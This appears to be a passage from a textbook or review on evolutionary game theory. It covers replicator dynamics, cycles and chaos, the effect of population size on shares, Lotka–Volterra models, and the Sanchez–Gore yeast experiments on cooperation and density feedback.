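On a path that spirals outwards, the population seems to settle on one type, then switches abruptly to the next and stays there for longer, so the path does not look like a cycle. If w = 1 and l = 2, and nearly everyone plays rock for 10 units of time, the share of scissors shrinks at rate 2, to about e^(−20), or two in a billion. Once paper has replaced rock, scissors recovers at rate 1, which takes about 20 units. Each stay is therefore about twice as long as the last. In a finite population one of the types would soon die out.

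Sigmund describes two biological cases. Males of the lizard *Uta stansburiana* either guard one female closely, guard several less closely, or sneak matings with unguarded females, and all three types coexist under selection. The bacterium *E. coli* has a strain that makes a poison, a strain that is immune but makes no poison, and an ordinary strain, and only one of the three survives.

The wins and losses need not be equal for all three pairs. Suppose rock gains 3 from scissors and loses 2 to paper, paper gains 1 from rock and loses 1 to scissors, and scissors gains 3 from paper and loses 1 to rock. The interior rest point is half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. According to a theorem that Hofbauer and Sigmund report, it attracts every interior path exactly when the determinant of the payoff matrix is positive. The determinant is positive here because the product of the three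 wins, 9, exceeds the product of the three losses, 2. The eigenvalues at the rest point are −0.125 ± 0.93i.

Yet this rest point is not an ESS. A group that plays rock 60%, paper 15% and scissors 25% of the time earns as much against the residents as they earn against each other, but it earns 0.285 against itself, while the residents earn 0.275 against it. If the population starts at that mix, relative entropy rises for a while, although the population still converges to the rest point.

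*A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) gives a test that separates the two properties. The test uses a smaller symmetric matrix built from the payoffs, and the interior rest point is an ESS exactly when all of that matrix's eigenvalues are positive. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for the even game with w = 2 and l = 1, but 9 and −1 for the uneven one.

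### Symmetric payoffs rule out cycles

Suppose that both partners in a meeting always receive the same payoff, so that a_ij = a_ji. Population genetics supplies the standard case, in which the types are variants of one gene and a_ij is the survival rate of an individual that inherits variants i and j. Mean fitness is then f̄ = Σ x_i a_ij x_j, summed over both i and j, and symmetry makes its two sources of change equal:

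df̄/dt = 2 Σ f_i dx_i/dt = 2 Σ x_i (f_i − f̄)²

The result is twice the variance of fitness, not just the variance as with constant fitness, because the types' own fitness changes too.

Selection therefore always increases mean fitness until the population reaches a rest point. A cycle would have to return to its starting mean fitness, so cycles are impossible. The ESSs are exactly the stable rest points, and they are the peaks of mean fitness. For example, let survival be 0.9 for two copies of variant 1, 1 for one copy of each variant, and 0.2 for two copies of variant 2. If the variants start with equal shares, mean survival starts at 0.775 and initially rises at a rate of 0.061 per unit of time. It rises towards its peak of 0.911, where variant 1 has a share of 89%. If there are several peaks, the starting shares determine which one the population approaches, and it need not be the highest.

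The height can be the mean fitness computed from an adjusted payoff matrix instead of the actual one. For two types, adding a suitable constant to one column always makes the matrix symmetric, and it does not affect the shares. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, adding 5 to every payoff from meeting a defector gives 3 to each of two cooperators, 5 to each partner in a mixed pair, and 6 to each of two defectors. As defectors take over, the mean of the adjusted payoffs rises from 3 to 6, while the actual mean fitness falls from 3 to 1.

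With more than two types, column constants can make the matrix symmetric only if a_ij + a_jk + a_ki = a_ik + a_kj + a_ji for every three types. In rock–paper–scissors the two sides are −3l and 3w, so the matrix can't be made symmetric and no such height exists. A similar climbing argument works for counts when sectors affect each other symmetrically.

### Limit cycles and chaos

In rock–paper–scissors with w = l, the closed loops fill the whole space, so they are not limit cycles. A limit cycle is isolated, and nearby paths approach it or move away from it. Hofbauer proved in 1981 that limit cycles cannot occur with three types and linear payoffs.

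The reason can be seen by following the ratios y_1 = x_1/x_3 and y_2 = x_2/x_3. If we rescale the speed of movement, which does not alter the shape of any path, they obey the Lotka–Volterra equations for two interacting species:

dy_1/dt = y_1 (r_1 + c_11 y_1 + c_12 y_2)

dy_2/dt = y_2 (r_2 + c_21 y_1 + c_22 y_2)

We give each small patch of the (y_1, y_2) plane the weight y_1^(α−1) y_2^(β−1). Apart from degenerate cases, which have no closed loops, we can choose α and β so that the weighted area of every region changes at the same constant rate δ as the population's movement carries the region along. The movement maps the region inside a closed loop onto itself, so its weighted area cannot change. Closed loops are therefore impossible unless δ is zero. Even then, a path can't spiral towards a loop, because the ring between them would lose weighted area. In rock–paper–scissors, δ = l − w,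 so loops appear only when wins and losses are equal.

This argument depends on linear payoffs and on offspring having the same type as their parents. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) finds limit cycles among three strategies when mutation turns some into others. *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle* (2023) finds one in rock–paper–scissors with nonlinear payoffs. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) finds stable limit cycles in the same game when random shocks alter the payoffs for the whole population at once. The shocks favour no type on average, but they add a nonlinear term to the growth of the shares. Birth and death rates that depend on population size can also create cycles.

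With four types, limit cycles are possible even when payoffs are linear. Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*, give this example:

| Payoff to | from type 1 | from type 2 | from type 3 | from type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −0.022 | −0.829 | −0.505 | 5.5 |
| Type 2 | 0.45 | −0.211 | 1.325 | −1.531 |
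| Type 3 | 1.295 | −0.008 | −0.326 | −0.96 |
| Type 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |

The interior rest point has shares of about 26%, 41%, 22% and 11%. Its eigenvalues are −0.34 and 0.011 ± 0.38i, so a disturbance fades in one direction but slowly spirals outwards in the other two. The spiral grows until it approaches a stable limit cycle.

The average shares over one turn of this cycle equal the shares at the unstable rest point. Each share returns to its starting value, so its net growth over the turn is zero, and each type's average payoff must equal the average of the mean payoff. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, the average shares must satisfy the same equations as the rest point. An observer who recorded only long-run averages could mistake the cycle for a steady mix.

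Chakraborty and colleagues also extend the idea of an ESS to cycles by comparing payoffs averaged over one full cycle. They prove that any cycle that passes this test is stable. Some stable cycles fail it, including a limit cycle of a second matrix with slightly different payoffs.

Four types can also produce chaos, in which the shares never settle or repeat and small differences between starting points grow. Simulations show chaotic attractors. The four-type equation is equivalent to the Lotka–Volterra equations for three species, and Hofbauer and Sigmund considered a full classification of these out of reach. *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (Yin, Chen and Sinopoli, 2026) has since completed a special case, classifying all conservative four-type systems in which the types coexist into exactly five classes. These systems are the counterpart of rock–paper–scissors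 with w = l.

### How often random games settle at a mixture

One way to estimate how common a stable mixture of all types is is to draw the payoffs at random many times. For two types in one population, the answer follows from symmetry, since each of the two payoff differences is equally likely to be positive or negative. Half of all games therefore have an interior rest point, and a quarter have a stable one.

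Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, extend this to several populations, such as firms and regulators, each with two strategies. Individuals meet members of their own population and of the others. Song, Duong and Han simulated a million games for each setting, drawing every payoff independently from a normal distribution.

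| Populations, with two strategies each | Interior rest point exists | It exists and is stable | Two or more stable rest points of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 21.6% | 5.4% | 34.6% |
| Three | 9.2% | 0.96% | 41.4% |

As populations are added, a stable mixture of everything becomes rare, and the outcome more often depends on the starting point. About 1% of games with two or three populations have no stable rest point, and in one of these games, the paths approach a cycle along the edges.

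The frequencies depend on how one draws the games and on who meets whom. When Song and colleagues randomly drew the coefficients of the two-population equations instead of the payoffs, an interior rest point existed in only 8.3% of games. If individuals meet only members of the other population, an interior rest point exists in 25% of games but is never stable. If they meet only members of their own population, an interior rest point also exists in 25% of games, and a quarter of those rest points are stable.

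*Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (Duong and Han, 2024) reviews a similar result for a single population with many types. When payoffs are uniformly or normally distributed, almost all ESSs include only a vanishing fraction of the types as the number of types grows. The paper also reports a study in which random mutants rarely produced cyclic dominance, as in rock–paper–scissors, because it requires more restrictive conditions than other outcomes.

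Random games in larger groups usually have far fewer interior rest points than the maximum. With two types, groups of d players and normally distributed payoffs, the expected number is close to √((d − 1)/2) when d is large, which is about 7 out of a possible 100 for groups of 101. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) reports that the probability of reaching the maximum tends to zero as the number of players or types grows.

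All of these figures assume independent payoffs, which Duong and Han consider too restrictive for real applications. Types that have coexisted for a long time are also not a random draw, because the combinations that could not coexist have disappeared.

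## Adding population size and testing whether shares can still be followed alone

In the games so far, fitness depended only on the shares, so we could solve the share equation without knowing how many individuals there were. Crowding can make the change in shares depend on the population size N as well. A nesting site may be worth a dangerous fight in a half-empty habitat, where most of the winner's young will survive, but not in a full one, where most of them will die. Hawks then gain share while the population is small and lose it once the population is large. A modeller has to rule out this kind of dependence before leaving N out.

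### The closure test

Because the shares add up to 1, we can write the replicator equation in terms of differences in fitness:

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ x_j (g_i − g_j)

Suppose that every difference has the form g_i − g_j = φ h_ij. Here h_ij depends only on the shares, while φ is a positive factor that may depend on the counts but is the same for every pair of types. Then

dx_i/dt = φ x_i Σ x_j h_ij

The factor φ speeds up or slows down the change in every share by the same proportion, so it affects how quickly the population moves through the possible mixes but not the path it takes. If we measure time on a clock that runs at rate φ, the counts drop out, leaving a closed equation for the shares.

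The condition is also necessary. If the shares follow the same path from a given mix for every N, they must leave that mix in the same direction for every N, and only their speed can differ. With two types there is only one difference to check, and the test is whether its sign at every mix is the same for every N.

In the following examples, r_i is the intrinsic growth rate of type i, f_i is a payoff that depends only on the shares, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the habitat can sustain.

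| Growth per head of type i | Difference g_i − g_j | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| f_i − cN | f_i − f_j | yes |
| f_i (1 − N/K) | (1 − N/K)(f_i − f_j) | yes, while N is below K |
| r + N f_i | N (f_i − f_j) | yes |
| r_i + f_i | r_i − r_j + f_i − f_j | yes |
| r_i + N f_i | r_i − r_j + N (f_i − f_j) | generally not |
| r_i − 10/N_i | r_i − r_j − (10/N)(1/x_i − 1/x_j) | generally not |

If the interactions depend only on the shares, the shares can still be followed alone when intrinsic growth rates differ. If the interactions strengthen as the population grows, unequal growth rates usually make this impossible. The last row is the example from the first section, where ten individuals of each type are removed per day, which has a larger effect when the population is small.

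### A closed equation can stop early

The test does not show how far along its path a population gets. *Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population* (Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues, 2021) multiplies every payoff by 1 − N/K. With a fixed payoff matrix this model passes the test, but selection slows as the habitat fills and stops when N reaches K.

The two types from the first section start with 100 and 900 individuals and now grow at 0.05 (1 − N/K) and 0.03 (1 − N/K) per day. If K is 10,000, type A's share rises from 10% to 30% and stays there, although A is always the fitter type. If K is 100,000, its share stops at 59%. Every mix is a rest point once the habitat is full, so the final shares depend on the starting numbers.

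The model of Bairagya and colleagues also includes a shared resource that cooperators replenish and defectors deplete. The shares stop changing when the population reaches K, so cooperators can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if they start out common enough.

The freeze depends on the assumption that nobody dies in a full habitat. Argasinski and Broom (2012), in *Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game*, note that selection continues if adults of all types die at some background rate, because the deaths keep making room for young. With a death rate of 0.01 per day for both types and K = 10,000, the population in the example settles at 8,000 and A's share approaches 1.

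### When intrinsic growth rates differ

For any number of species, the Lotka–Volterra equations for counts are:

dN_i/dt = N_i (r_i + Σ a_ij N_j)

Here a_ij is the effect of one individual of type j on the growth rate of type i, so interactions become stronger as the population grows. With equal intrinsic growth rates the model passes the test, and the shares follow the replicator equation for the matrix a_ij. Tarnita and Traulsen examine what happens when the rates differ, using this example:

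| Effect on | of type 1 | of type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −3 | −5 |
| Type 2 | 1 | −4 |

The entries have the same ranking as the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, with type 1 as the cooperator. Both types have an intrinsic growth rate of 1, and counts are in millions. Type 2 alone settles at 1/4. At that count, a rare type 1 has a growth rate of 1 − 5/4 = −1/4, so it dies out, as the replicator equation predicts.

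Now raise type 1's intrinsic rate to 1.5. When rare, it grows at 1.5 − 5/4 = 1/4, so it spreads. At the rest point both growth rates are zero:

1.5 − 3N_1 − 5N_2 = 0

1 + N_1 − 4N_2 = 0

The solution is N_1 = 1/17 and N_2 = 4.5/17, or about 59,000 and 265,000 individuals. The rest point is stable, and type 1 makes up 2/11 of the population, or 18%. The two types coexist whenever type 1's rate exceeds 5/4, and at a rate of 2 its share is 37.5%.

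The closure test shows why the shares alone can't predict this. With x as the share of type 1,

g_1 − g_2 = 0.5 − N(1 + 3x)

When the types are equally common, type 1 grows faster than type 2 by 0.25 if the total population is 0.1, and more slowly by 0.25 if it is 0.3, so no equation that contains only x can give both results.

Tarnita and Traulsen work out the general rule for two types that each limit their own growth and together cannot grow without bound. If r_1 > r_2 > 0, the types coexist when a_21 > a_11 (r_2/r_1) and a_12 > a_22 (r_1/r_2). If both inequalities are reversed, the starting counts determine which type wins. If only one holds, one type takes over. With equal rates, the inequalities reduce to the usual comparisons within the columns of the payoff matrix. Changing the ratio of the rates can turn any of these outcomes into another.

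This is why they object to game labels. The payoffs in the matrix above are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, but with unequal rates there is no dilemma. A biologist who calls the types "cooperators" and "defectors" will expect the cooperators to disappear and will look for a special mechanism when they don't. Tarnita and Traulsen argue that this has happened with yeast that secretes a sugar-digesting enzyme. They also object to comparing cooperation within a species to mutualism between species. In their classification, mutualism corresponds to games in which both types persist, such as hawks and doves, not to the prisoner's dilemma.

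Unequal intrinsic growth rates also help explain how cyclic communities could form. In rock–paper–scissors with equal rates, paper that arrives in a population of rock replaces it before scissors can arrive. Tarnita and Traulsen give each type an effect of −1 on itself, 0.3 on the type that beats it and −2.3 on the type it beats. If rock's intrinsic rate is 2.5 and the others' is 1, rock and paper settle together at counts of 0.12 and 1.04. Rare scissors then grow at a rate of 1.04, and all three types settle at 0.50 rock, 0.88 paper and 0.12 scissors.

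### What a defender of the replicator equation can answer

One answer is that the criticism does not apply to many uses of the equation. Tarnita and Traulsen themselves accept the equation where it clearly applies, such as in human social behaviour. When people copy each other's behaviour and nobody is born or dies, behaviours have no intrinsic growth rates.

Another answer is to put the growth rates in the matrix. If g_i = r_i + f_i, where f_i depends only on the shares, adding r_i to every entry in row i makes the replicator equation exact. Barker-Clarke and colleagues handle intrinsic fitness this way in their cancer matrices. For this form of fitness, unequal growth rates make the replicator equation fail only if the matrix leaves them out, although Tarnita and Traulsen write that unequal rates make it fail even when interactions are frequency-dependent.

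The two kinds of interaction give different predictions from the same numbers. If the effects in the example depended on shares instead of counts, type 1's advantage would be 0.5 − (1 + 3x), which is always negative, so type 1 would die out with its rate of 1.5. It would coexist with type 2 only if its rate exceeded type 2's by between 1 and 4. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, and an experimenter can settle that part for a given pair of types by repeating the measurement at the same shares and different densities.

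A defender can also turn the counts into shares by adding a type, a method that comes from a theorem by the mathematician Josef Hofbauer. *New Study Calls for a Rethink of Cooperation in Biology* (2025), a Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology press statement on Tarnita and Traulsen's work, describes this addition as artificial but usually necessary to fit growth differences into the framework.

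### Hofbauer's equivalence

Hofbauer showed that the Lotka–Volterra equations for n types are equivalent to a replicator equation for n + 1 types. The additional type is a dummy that earns nothing from any meeting, and every other type i earns r_i from meeting it. For the example with r_1 = 1.5, the matrix is:

| Payoff to | from type 1 | from type 2 | from the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −3 | −5 | 1.5 |
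| Type 2 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Dummy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let y_i be the shares in this larger game, with y_0 for the dummy, and let z_i = y_i / y_0. Mean fitness cancels from the growth of a ratio, and the dummy's payoff is zero, so

dz_i/dt = z_i (r_i y_0 + Σ a_ij y_j) = y_0 z_i (r_i + Σ a_ij z_j)

Apart from the positive factor y_0, which changes only the speed, this is the Lotka–Volterra equation with z_i as the count. The dummy's share is 1/(1 + N), so it falls as the population grows. At the rest point in the example, the shares are 2/45 for type 1, 9/45 for type 2 and 34/45 for the dummy. Dividing the shares of types 1 and 2 by the dummy's share gives their counts, 1/17 and 4.5/17.

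The method is exact, but it saves no work, because three shares that add up to 1 have two unknowns, just as two counts do. It also doesn't justify the label "prisoner's dilemma", because the three-type game isn't one. A biologist who drew conclusions from the 2 × 2 matrix alone would still be wrong.

The equivalence is more useful for applying theorems from one field to the other. For example, the proof that three types with linear payoffs have no limit cycles relies on the equations for two species. In *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026) apply a result about species to games. They study ecosystems in which we know only the signs of the growth rates and interactions, and ask whether any values with those signs allow stable coexistence.

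For some patterns of signs, none do. Suppose two species each decline at a rate of 1 when alone, and each individual lowers its own species' growth rate by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The rest point with a count of 1 for each species is unstable. If the counts start equal and below 1, both species die out, and if they start equal and above 1, both grow without limit. Çelik and colleagues prove that no number of such species can stably coexist if each depends on the others and all interactions are pairwise. Each impossible pattern corresponds to a range of payoff matrices for which no evolutionarily stable strategy includes every type.

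These results apply only to pairwise interactions. Çelik and colleagues show that, for any growth rates and pairwise effects, adding suitable interactions among three or four individuals can make coexistence stable. In one of their examples, four species that depend on each other settle at a count of 1 each because every pair of individuals also slightly lowers the growth of all four species. Hofbauer's method still works with these interactions, but the game is played in larger groups instead of pairs.

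### Payoffs that set the carrying capacity

In the models above, payoffs change growth rates directly. They could instead determine how much crowding a type can tolerate, since successful individuals may need less food or be better at driving off rivals. Novak, Chatterjee and Nowak (2013), in *Density games*, model this with

g_i = r_i (1 − N/K_i), where K_i = Σ a_ij x_j

All payoffs are positive, and each type's payoff is its carrying capacity. At a rest point, every type present must have K_i = N, so all of them earn the same payoff. The replicator equation has the same condition, so the shares at rest are the same. A pure population also resists invasion under the same conditions as in the replicator equation.

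The intrinsic growth rates don't affect where the rest points are, unlike in Tarnita and Traulsen's example. Suppose all payoffs are 10, except that type 1 earns 9.9 against itself. If type 1 grows 50 times as fast as type 2, it fills the habitat first but still slowly loses to type 2. So a higher growth rate can rescue a type in one model of crowding but not in another.

If the growth rates are equal, the difference in fitness is rN(1/K_j − 1/K_i), and the model has a closed share equation. If they differ, it usually fails the test, and coexistence may become unstable. Consider these payoffs:

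| Payoff to | from type 1 | from type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Type 2 | 1.1 | 5 |

Each type does better than the other when rare. The replicator equation therefore predicts stable coexistence, with type 1 at 98%. In the density game, the total at this rest point is 1.18. For two coexisting types, the stability condition of Novak and colleagues is equivalent to

r_1 x_1 (2 − a_11/N) + r_2 x_2 (2 − a_22/N) > 0

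with x_1, x_2 and N taken at the rest point. Here this gives 1.127 r_1 − 0.0441 r_2 > 0, so the rest point loses stability once type 2 grows more than about 25.6 times as fast as type 1. The counts then approach a limit cycle.

This happens because type 2 earns 5 from its own kind, far more than the total of 1.18 at the rest point. A small increase in type 2 raises its own carrying capacity, so type 2, which grows fast, keeps increasing while type 1 hardly responds. As type 2 becomes common, type 1's carrying capacity rises towards 10 and type 1 slowly catches up. Neither type gains much from meeting type 1, so both carrying capacities then fall, type 2 quickly declines, and the cycle begins again.

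The threshold can be less extreme. In an example from Novak and colleagues, with payoffs of 0.8 and 10 to type 1 and 1 and 9 to type 2, the cycle appears when type 2 grows about 4.5 times as fast as type 1. When they modeled crowding as lowering only the birth rate, the conditions on the payoffs were the same, but cycles began at different growth rates. The Lotka–Volterra equations can't produce such a cycle with two types, because each type's growth rate is linear in the counts.

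### Crowding and finding a mate

Crowding lowers growth in dense populations, but growth can also be low in sparse ones, for instance because individuals have trouble finding mates. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. Kuperman (2026), in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics*, includes both effects in each type's birth rate:

b(u) = u(1 − u)/(u + a)

The variable u is the type's count divided by K, and u/(u + a) is the chance of finding a mate, which is one half when u = a. The factor 1 − u represents crowding, which in this model comes only from the type's own members. Fitness is b(u) minus a death rate m, plus the payoff from a game.

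If N is free to change, the difference in fitness between two types contains b(Nx_i/K) − b(Nx_j/K), and the model fails the closure test. If an outside regulator instead removes individuals of all types at the same rate per head, just fast enough to hold N at K, then u equals the share x_i and the share equation closes exactly. Laboratories do this with a turbidostat, a culture vessel that dilutes its contents to keep the density constant. The death rate m cancels if it is the same for every type. If it differs, we can subtract each type's rate from its row of the matrix.

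With two types and a regulated total, the birth term always favours the rarer type. This can keep cooperators alive in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a is 0.1 and cooperators earn 0.3 less than defectors at every mix. Without the birth term, cooperators always die out. With it, they die out if they start below 6% of the population, but otherwise settle at 27%. If they earn over 0.376 less than defectors, they die out whatever their starting share.

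Kuperman traces this advantage to crowding, since a rare type has more room in its own niche. Difficulty in finding mates only weakens the advantage. If all types crowd each other equally and the regulator holds the population below K, the rare type has no extra room and still has trouble finding mates, so a minority of cooperators can't persist. Separate niches are plausible for competing species or strains, but less so for two behaviours within one interbreeding population.

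In rock–paper–scissors, the regulator can determine whether the equal mix is stable. Let a = 0.5, with a winner gaining 1.05 and a loser losing 0.95. The equal mix would be stable in the ordinary replicator equation, but at a regulated density the birth term makes it unstable. Disturbances grow at a rate of 0.01, and the shares approach a stable limit cycle. Without the regulator and with m = 0.1, disturbances to the equal mix shrink at a rate of 0.57, and each type settles at about 0.9K.

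Without the regulator, however, a population that starts close to a single type never reaches the equal mix. Its shares swing more and more widely, as in the game where losses exceed wins. In Kuperman's simulation, the rarest type's density fell below 10^−50 of K, so that type would be extinct in any real population. Both outcomes are possible as long as wins exceed losses by less than 2m, which is 0.2 here. A modeller who fixes N would predict a cycle that doesn't occur in the free population and miss the risk of extinction.

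### Keeping births and deaths apart

Fitness is births minus deaths, and crowding may affect the two differently. In Argasinski and Broom's 2012 model of hawks and doves, young survive only if they find a free site, which happens with probability 1 − N/K. A fight between two hawks kills each of them with probability d before they can breed. Let W be the number of young from a contest that an animal wins, W_b the number that it has without a contest, and b the chance that it survives all other dangers. If h is the share of hawks,

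g_hawk − g_dove = (1 − N/K) [W(1 − hd)/2 − W_b h d] − b h d

The model fails the closure test because crowding reduces the value of young but not the adult's risk of death. It becomes the classical game only if there is no crowding, W_b = 0 and b = 1. The prize is then W and the loss from injury is d(W + 2), which includes W because a hawk that dies before breeding also loses its young. If W = 2, hawks and doves coexist only if more than half of the hawks that fight other hawks die. Field biologists could check this condition, whereas the cost and benefit in "cost exceeds benefit" have no obvious unit.

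Background fertility cancels in the classical equation, but it matters here because a dead hawk also loses the W_b young it would have had without fighting.

Argasinski and Broom simulated a habitat for 10,000 animals with W = 5, W_b = 0, d = 0.8 and b = 0.99. In an empty habitat these values would favour a mix with 90% hawks. The population started with 20 animals, 20% of them hawks. The hawks' share rose while there was room for their young, then fell as the sites filled, and settled at 1.3% in a population of 9,959.

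The starting population size can also determine the outcome. With W = 10, W_b = 0.1, d = 0.5 and b = 0.9, Argasinski and Broom started two populations with 5% hawks. The one that began with 20 animals ended as 7,843 hawks, while the one that began with 9,763 animals settled at about a quarter hawks. In the small population, hawks became very common before the habitat filled. Their fights then killed so many adults that sites stayed free, which kept the young valuable enough to justify fighting.

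These two runs also test a common shortcut, which is to assume that N is always at the level where births balance deaths for the current mix and substitute that level into the share equation. The resulting closed equation predicts the correct outcome for the population that started near that level, but the wrong one for the population that started with 20 animals.

Argasinski and Broom (2017), in *Interaction rates, vital rates, background fitness and replicator dynamics*, show when the shortcut is safe. They add births and deaths from everything other than the contests, at rates that are the same for hawks and doves. These rates don't appear in the share equation, but they affect the shares through N. For W = 0.8 and d = 0.5, their equations give these rest points:

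| Other births and deaths, per head | Share of hawks | Population as a share of K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 and 0.006 | 1.2% | 99% |
| 0.08 and 0.06 | 10% | 86% |
| 20 and 15 | 46% | 26% |

The contests are the same in all three cases. With the highest rates, contests account for so few of the births and deaths that N quickly settles near a quarter of K, almost regardless of the number of hawks. The shares then change slowly while N stays nearly constant, so a closed equation is a good approximation. With the lower rates, N and the shares change at similar speeds, so a modeller has to solve both equations together. Argasinski and Broom conclude that one can't treat selection as weak for common events such as fights over mates or food, because these cause many of the births and deaths that determine N.

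## Measuring shares and counts together: the yeast experiments

Equations can show how shares and counts might affect each other, but testing whether this happens in a living population requires measuring both. The clearest test so far comes from yeast. A game in which groups shrink when the population is sparse illustrates what the experimenters were looking for.

### The ecological public goods game

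In the public goods game with constant returns, all group members share equally what the cooperators produce. If each cooperator contributes 1 and each contribution is multiplied by r, a cooperator in a group of size S gets back r/S from its own contribution, so it gains from contributing only if the group is smaller than r.

Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli added population size to this game in 2006. They later published a correction, which upheld their conclusion that the feedback from population size can maintain cooperation. The full analysis is by Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*. Let ρ be the density, meaning the total population as a fraction of the most the habitat can hold, and let x be the share of cooperators. Each group has n places. One belongs to the individual whose payoff we are calculating, and somebody occupies each of the others with probability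 ρ. An individual who is alone plays no game. Offspring need vacant space, so births per head are 1 − ρ times the sum of a baseline rate b and the payoff. Everyone dies at rate d. Then

dx/dt = (1 − ρ) x(1 − x) A(ρ)

dρ/dt = ρ [(1 − ρ)(b + x(r − 1)(1 − (1 − ρ)^(n−1))) − d]

where A(ρ) is the cooperators' average payoff minus the defectors':

A(ρ) = (r/n)(1 − (1 − ρ)^n)/ρ − 1 − (r − 1)(1 − ρ)^(n−1)

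This is the average of r/S − 1 over the possible group sizes, with lone individuals counted as zero. For groups of up to eight and r = 3, it changes sign as the habitat fills:

| Density | Average group size | Cooperators' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| 31% | 3.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | −0.27 |
| 100% | 8 | −0.63 |

The game therefore fails the closure test, because density and shares affect each other. In a dense population the groups are large, so defectors gain share. Payoffs then fall, births drop below deaths, and the population shrinks. Cooperators regain the advantage in the smaller groups, and if their share recovers in time, the population grows again. With b = 1 and d = 1.2, for example, a population at 10% density grows again once cooperators make up more than 32% of it. The two types can settle at a density of 31%, with 40% cooperators. Cooperators alone would reach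 a density of 60%, and defectors alone would die out.

Cooperators and defectors could not coexist in this game if the population size were fixed. The advantage A(ρ) does not depend on x, so cooperators would always die out at a constant density of 50% and always take over at a constant density of 10%.

Hauert and colleagues worked out what happens for different values of r, with the same b, d and group size:

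| Factor r | Outcome from a favourable start |
|---|---|
| below 2.08 | extinction |
| 2.08 to 2.37 | extinction, except that lasting cycles are possible just below 2.37 |
| 2.37 to 3.52 | coexistence, which the population approaches in a spiral |
| 3.52 to 6.53 | coexistence without oscillations |
| above 6.53 | cooperators only |

Cooperators can win even when r is below 8, the full group size, because the habitat never fills. If the population starts with too few individuals or too many defectors, it dies out for every value of r. This risk disappears if the baseline birth rate exceeds the death rate, because defectors can then survive without cooperators.

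### Yeast that feeds its neighbours

Baker's yeast grows well on the simple sugars glucose and fructose, which it can obtain by breaking down sucrose. Cells with the gene *SUC2* make invertase, an enzyme that does this just outside the cell membrane. The producing cell keeps only about 1% of the sugar released, and the rest drifts away to other cells. Researchers in this field call the producing cells cooperators and cells without the gene cheaters.

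A sparse culture releases too little sugar to support rapid growth. Koschwanez, Foster and Murray (2011) found, in *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast as a Model*, that a single laboratory yeast cell cannot start a population at low sucrose concentrations, even though it makes the enzyme. The 1% of the sugar that cooperators keep matters most in such conditions, because it gives them a little sugar while cheaters have almost none. In a dense culture, sugar is plentiful, and cheaters grow faster because they don't spend resources making the enzyme.

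Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tested whether these effects form a loop. They gave cooperators a yellow fluorescent protein and cheaters a red one, and grew mixtures of the two in small wells of sucrose medium. After 23.5 hours they measured each culture, diluted a sample 667-fold into fresh medium, and let it grow again. A culture must therefore multiply 667-fold each day, or double about 9.4 times, to keep its numbers steady.

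Each day Sanchez and Gore estimated the total number of cells from the cloudiness of the culture, and the share of cooperators with a flow cytometer, which detects the colour of each cell. According to them, earlier experimenters missed the feedback because they restored the same density at the start of every cycle. Diluting by a fixed factor lets the density change.

In four initial cultures, the share of cooperators and the population density rose and fell over time with no obvious pattern. When Sanchez and Gore plotted the share against the density, each culture followed an orderly curve. They then started 60 cultures from different combinations of share and density and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations. Some spiralled towards a mixed equilibrium of 5.78 × 10⁴ cells per microlitre with 8.6% cooperators. The others collapsed even as their share of cooperators rose. A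 boundary, or separatrix, divides the starting points that lead to the two outcomes. Another 60 cultures, started near the mixed equilibrium and followed for eight days, also spiralled.

Sanchez and Gore reproduced this map with a simple model that has a threshold density of cooperators. Below the threshold, both types grow slowly, but cooperators grow faster than cheaters. Above it, both grow fast, with cheaters growing faster, until the nutrients run out. The model differs slightly from the public goods game, where the advantage depends on the total density rather than the density of cooperators.

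In their commentary *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, Allen and Nowak (2013) described the experiment as, to their knowledge, the first empirical demonstration of this feedback in the evolution of cooperation.

Tarnita and Traulsen object to the label "cooperation" for this yeast and argue that the Lotka–Volterra equations would have made the coexistence of the two strains unsurprising. However, the bounded version they analyse has no separatrix between survival and collapse, so when both types are present, the population either always dies out or never does, whatever the starting numbers. A model of the yeast needs growth per head to rise with density when cooperators are scarce.

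### Shocks that a cell count does not predict

Pure cultures of cooperators settled at 59,600 cells per microlitre, only 3% more than the mixed cultures. This difference is smaller than the measurement uncertainty, so someone who counted only total cells would have considered the two kinds of culture equally healthy. But the mixed cultures contained about 5,000 cooperators per microlitre, compared with about 60,000 in the pure cultures.

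Sanchez and Gore tested both kinds of culture in three ways, with six replicates of each:

| Change in daily dilution | Surviving pure cultures | Surviving mixed cultures |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-fold for one day, then 667-fold again | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, suddenly and permanently | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| from 667-fold to 1,333-fold, then ten days later to 1,739-fold | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

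The first shock left about 370 cells in each well, whether the culture was pure or mixed. All of the surviving cells in a pure culture made invertase, but only about 31 did in a mixed culture. Sanchez and Gore repeated the test at ten dilution strengths and concluded that the mixed cultures were about five times less resilient than the pure ones.

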